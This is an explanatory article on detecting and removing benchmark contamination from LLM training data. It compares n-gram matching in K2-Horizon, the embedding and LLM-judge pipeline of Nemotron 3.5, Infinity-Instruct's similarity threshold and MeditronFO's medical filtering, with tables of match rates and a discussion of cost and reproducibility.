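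### A tiny share of the corpus and a large share of the test

A small share of a corpus's documents can contain much of a test, as with HumanEval in Evol CodeAlpaca, so a contamination rate of 0.026% is not necessarily negligible. Neither is a rate of 0.01% or lower, which was found in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match. For example, if 500 of a corpus's 10 million records each contain a different MATH-500 problem, the corpus contains the whole benchmark at a contamination rate of 0.005%.

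The K2-Horizon counts show how many times a few documents can be copied. Dividing matches by test questions gives the average number of copies per question.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Matches | Documents removed | Matches per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 5,852 | 3,818 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5,218 | 966 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1,619 | 1,462 | 3.2 |
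| HumanEval+ | 164 | 353 | 341 | 2.2 |

A single document can also contain many questions. The 966 documents with GSM8K questions averaged more than five each, and 32 documents accounted for 565 matches with a test of causal judgement.

If m matches fell at random on a test of T questions, the expected share of questions with at least one match would be

1 − (1 − 1/T)^m.

This gives 96% for MATH-500 and 88% for HumanEval+. The true shares are probably lower, because some questions are copied far more often than others. *K2-Horizon* doesn't report how many different questions were matched. The Nemotron 3.5 developers do report this for their own data, where the matches are strongly concentrated on certain questions.

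### Nemotron 3.5: word overlap, embeddings and a judge

NVIDIA searched the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for Nemotron 3.5 against 30 benchmarks. Yang and colleagues had proposed the basic method of retrieving similar records and asking an LLM judge about each pair. NVIDIA's version has these settings:

1. **Normalisation.** Keep only the user's turn or the reinforcement-learning prompt, and strip out any template text that recurs throughout the dataset.
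2. **Word overlap.** Calculate the share of a benchmark question's 8-grams and 13-grams that occur in the sample.
3. **Embedding similarity.** Cut both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, each starting 256 bytes after the last. Compute an embedding for every window with a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and take the highest cosine similarity between any two windows.
4. **Selection.** For each benchmark question, take the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each measure. Send a pair to the judge only if its embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or its word overlap is at least 0.5.
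5. **Judging.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 read up to 8,000 characters of each text, explain its reasoning in a sentence, choose a label, and rate the severity from 0 (harmless) to 4 (must be removed).
6. **Removal.** Delete the sample if the label is one of the four kinds of contamination and the severity is 3 or 4.

The windows in step 3 help the program find short questions inside long prompts. An embedding of a whole worksheet reflects its general content, so a single exercise may have little effect on the embedding. With windows, the program compares the exercise with a passage of about the same length.

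The next table applies the judge's labels to the baker's question, as if it were the benchmark item.

| Label | Definition | Possible training question | Contamination? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct copy | The same text with at most minor edits | The same question with "sold" for "sells" | yes |
| Paraphrase | The same specific problem in other words | The museum question with the same numbers | yes |
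| Answer leakage | Solving it also yields the benchmark's answer | The baker charges 2 euros a loaf. How much does she take in all? | yes |
| Method leakage | The same method, with only surface details or numbers changed | The question with 15 loaves | yes |
| Style overlap | Only the same topic or format | A different bakery problem, about oven times | no |
| No contamination | Unrelated | A question about Roman history | no |

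The judge rates severity separately from the label, so it can label the 15-loaf question as method leakage and still rate it too mild to remove. The Tülu 3 and Apertus rules remove the 15-loaf question because most of its words match, and they keep the museum question because almost none of its words do.

### Tests of the judge

The Nemotron developers tested the pipeline on benchmark questions they had altered in 13 ways, at four strengths. They mixed 4,361 altered versions of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark, with 731 tasks from another software benchmark. They also mixed 9,702 altered versions of GPQA Diamond questions with 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows the percentage of altered questions that the three measures together matched to the right original.

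| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (verbatim copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| More abstract version of the problem | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

On Terminal-Bench, word overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered tasks, embeddings alone found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. None produced a false match, though the developers had to set the embedding threshold at 0.85 to avoid them. The judge found 79.1% of the altered versions of GPQA questions, with one false match. These rates depend on the mix of alterations, which may differ from the mix in real data. They may also understate the judge's accuracy, because the strongest alterations made some questions impossible to trace to their source.

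The false-match rate may be higher in real use, where the judge mostly receives pairs that the program selected for their similarity. The unrelated questions in the test came from other benchmarks, so few of them can have been close variants of the question they were compared with. The developers describe some of the judge's correct decisions but do not report a human check of a random sample.

### The 20,671 removed samples

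The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which implies a corpus of roughly 23 million samples. Supervised fine-tuning data accounted for 14,793 of them and reinforcement-learning data for 5,878. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the questions on the list, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

That is about 11 samples per matched question. If each sample had matched a question at random, the samples would have covered about half of the roughly 30,000 questions, not 6%. Leaks evidently cluster on well-known material. A quarter of the MATH-500 problems had a match, as did about 15% of the items in IFBench (a test of following instructions) and KernelBench (a programming test). MMLU-Pro had the most matched questions, 1,254, or about a tenth of the benchmark. Eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones for agents and experts, had no matches.

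Many of the removed samples would have been hard to find by word matching. A well-known puzzle about travelling a short distance had spread through collections of chat prompts in several languages, sometimes with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert test, appeared as steps in longer problems. Other cases were simpler, such as Terminal-Bench tasks that appeared nearly word for word in reinforcement-learning prompts, with different file paths and some added set-up instructions.

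### Infinity-Instruct: a similarity threshold with no judge

Li and colleagues at BAAI used a much simpler filter for Infinity-Instruct, the embedding comparison with a threshold of 0.3 described in the first section. They computed the embeddings with the BGE model and confirmed the threshold by hand. They describe this step for the 1.5 million chat instructions that language models wrote. It is unclear whether they also applied it to the 7.4 million instructions they selected from public datasets, where verbatim test questions seem more likely. They don't report how much they removed.

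The Nemotron 3.5 results show that a similarity threshold alone is not enough to identify contamination. Only about 3% of the pairs that its judge examined were severe contamination, although every pair had exceeded a threshold for embedding similarity or word overlap. Deleting everything above those thresholds would have removed a lot of harmless data. Raising the embedding threshold until the false matches disappeared would have missed 39% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model, so neither NVIDIA's 0.75 nor BAAI's 0.3 is a safe default for a different model.

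The way BAAI selected its programming data made a good filter more important. Li and colleagues chose instructions whose overall distribution resembled that of HumanEval prompts. HumanEval has no training set, so they were matching their data to the test. This is a form of training on the test task, and it makes the selection more likely to include copies and paraphrases of the test questions. They later reported HumanEval scores for the models they trained on Infinity-Instruct.

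### Cost, mistakes and dependence on the judge

Word matching takes the least computation of these methods because it only requires looking up each n-gram in an index. That made it practical for K2-Horizon to search a whole pretraining corpus. Embeddings require running a neural network over all the text, and overlapping windows roughly double the amount of text to process. A 2,048-byte prompt, for example, has seven windows.

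The judge needs by far the most compute per comparison, but it processes very few pairs. Nemotron's 23 million samples and 30,000 benchmark questions make about 700 billion possible pairs. If each removed sample was in one severely contaminated pair, the 3% rate implies that the judge processed about 700,000 pairs, or one in a million. A company training a large model can afford this, though a small group cleaning a public dataset may not be able to.

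The search saves work but misses some copies. A contaminated sample stays in the corpus if it isn't among a question's top candidates or if it falls below both thresholds. Because a search returns at most 24 candidates per question, it can't find every copy of a question that occurs more than 24 times, as some HumanEval problems probably did in Evol CodeAlpaca. Repeating the search after each round of deletions would find more copies.

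Wrong deletions matter less when a corpus is large and the deletions are few. Even if half of the 20,671 deleted samples were harmless, Nemotron 3.5 would have lost less than 0.05% of its data to wrong deletions. The loss could matter more for a small dataset in one subject, especially if the benchmark covers standard exercises that any course would include.

Using a judge also makes the result harder to reproduce. Anyone with the same data and the K2-Horizon code should get the same matches, and K2-Horizon's developers log every line they remove. NVIDIA plans to release its pipeline, but the decisions depend on a commercial model that its owner could change or withdraw. Another judge might distinguish severity 2 from severity 3 differently, which would change both the corpus and the reported contamination rate.

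The K2-Horizon developers instead accept a known gap, stating that their search will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. In the audit of Olmo 3's training data, published word-matching filters removed only a small fraction of the semantic duplicates.

### Benchmarks that are not on the list

These methods protect only the benchmarks that the developers choose. K2-Horizon's training data may still contain questions from the other 181 entries in its registry, because the developers searched for them but did not delete the matches. The 27 entries they acted on do not include Humanity's Last Exam or Terminal-Bench, although *K2-Horizon* reports scores on both. Nemotron's list of 30 omits LiveCodeBench, on which the larger model scored 88.2%, as well as GSM8K and HumanEval. Anyone who reuses the data to train a model that will be tested on GSM8K or HumanEval would have to search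 the data again.

Adapting a model to a new use usually requires a new list of benchmarks to filter against. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Apertus and other models for medicine, and applied the Apertus filter with medical benchmarks on the list. It removed 4,197 of 600,361 examples (0.70%). Nearly all of them, 4,113, came from a merged collection of seven public medical datasets, which lost 1.9% of its rows. The filter matched 2,856 of the removed rows to MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The evaluation used 4,183 MedMCQA questions, so if each row matched a different one, the merged data contained about two thirds of the test.

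The same corpus included 214,648 questions that a language model had written after reading five examples from the merged collection. Only 59 matched a benchmark. But Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe decontamination as a later step, so some of the examples given to the model may have been test questions. If the model reworded them, an 8-gram search would probably have missed the reworded versions.
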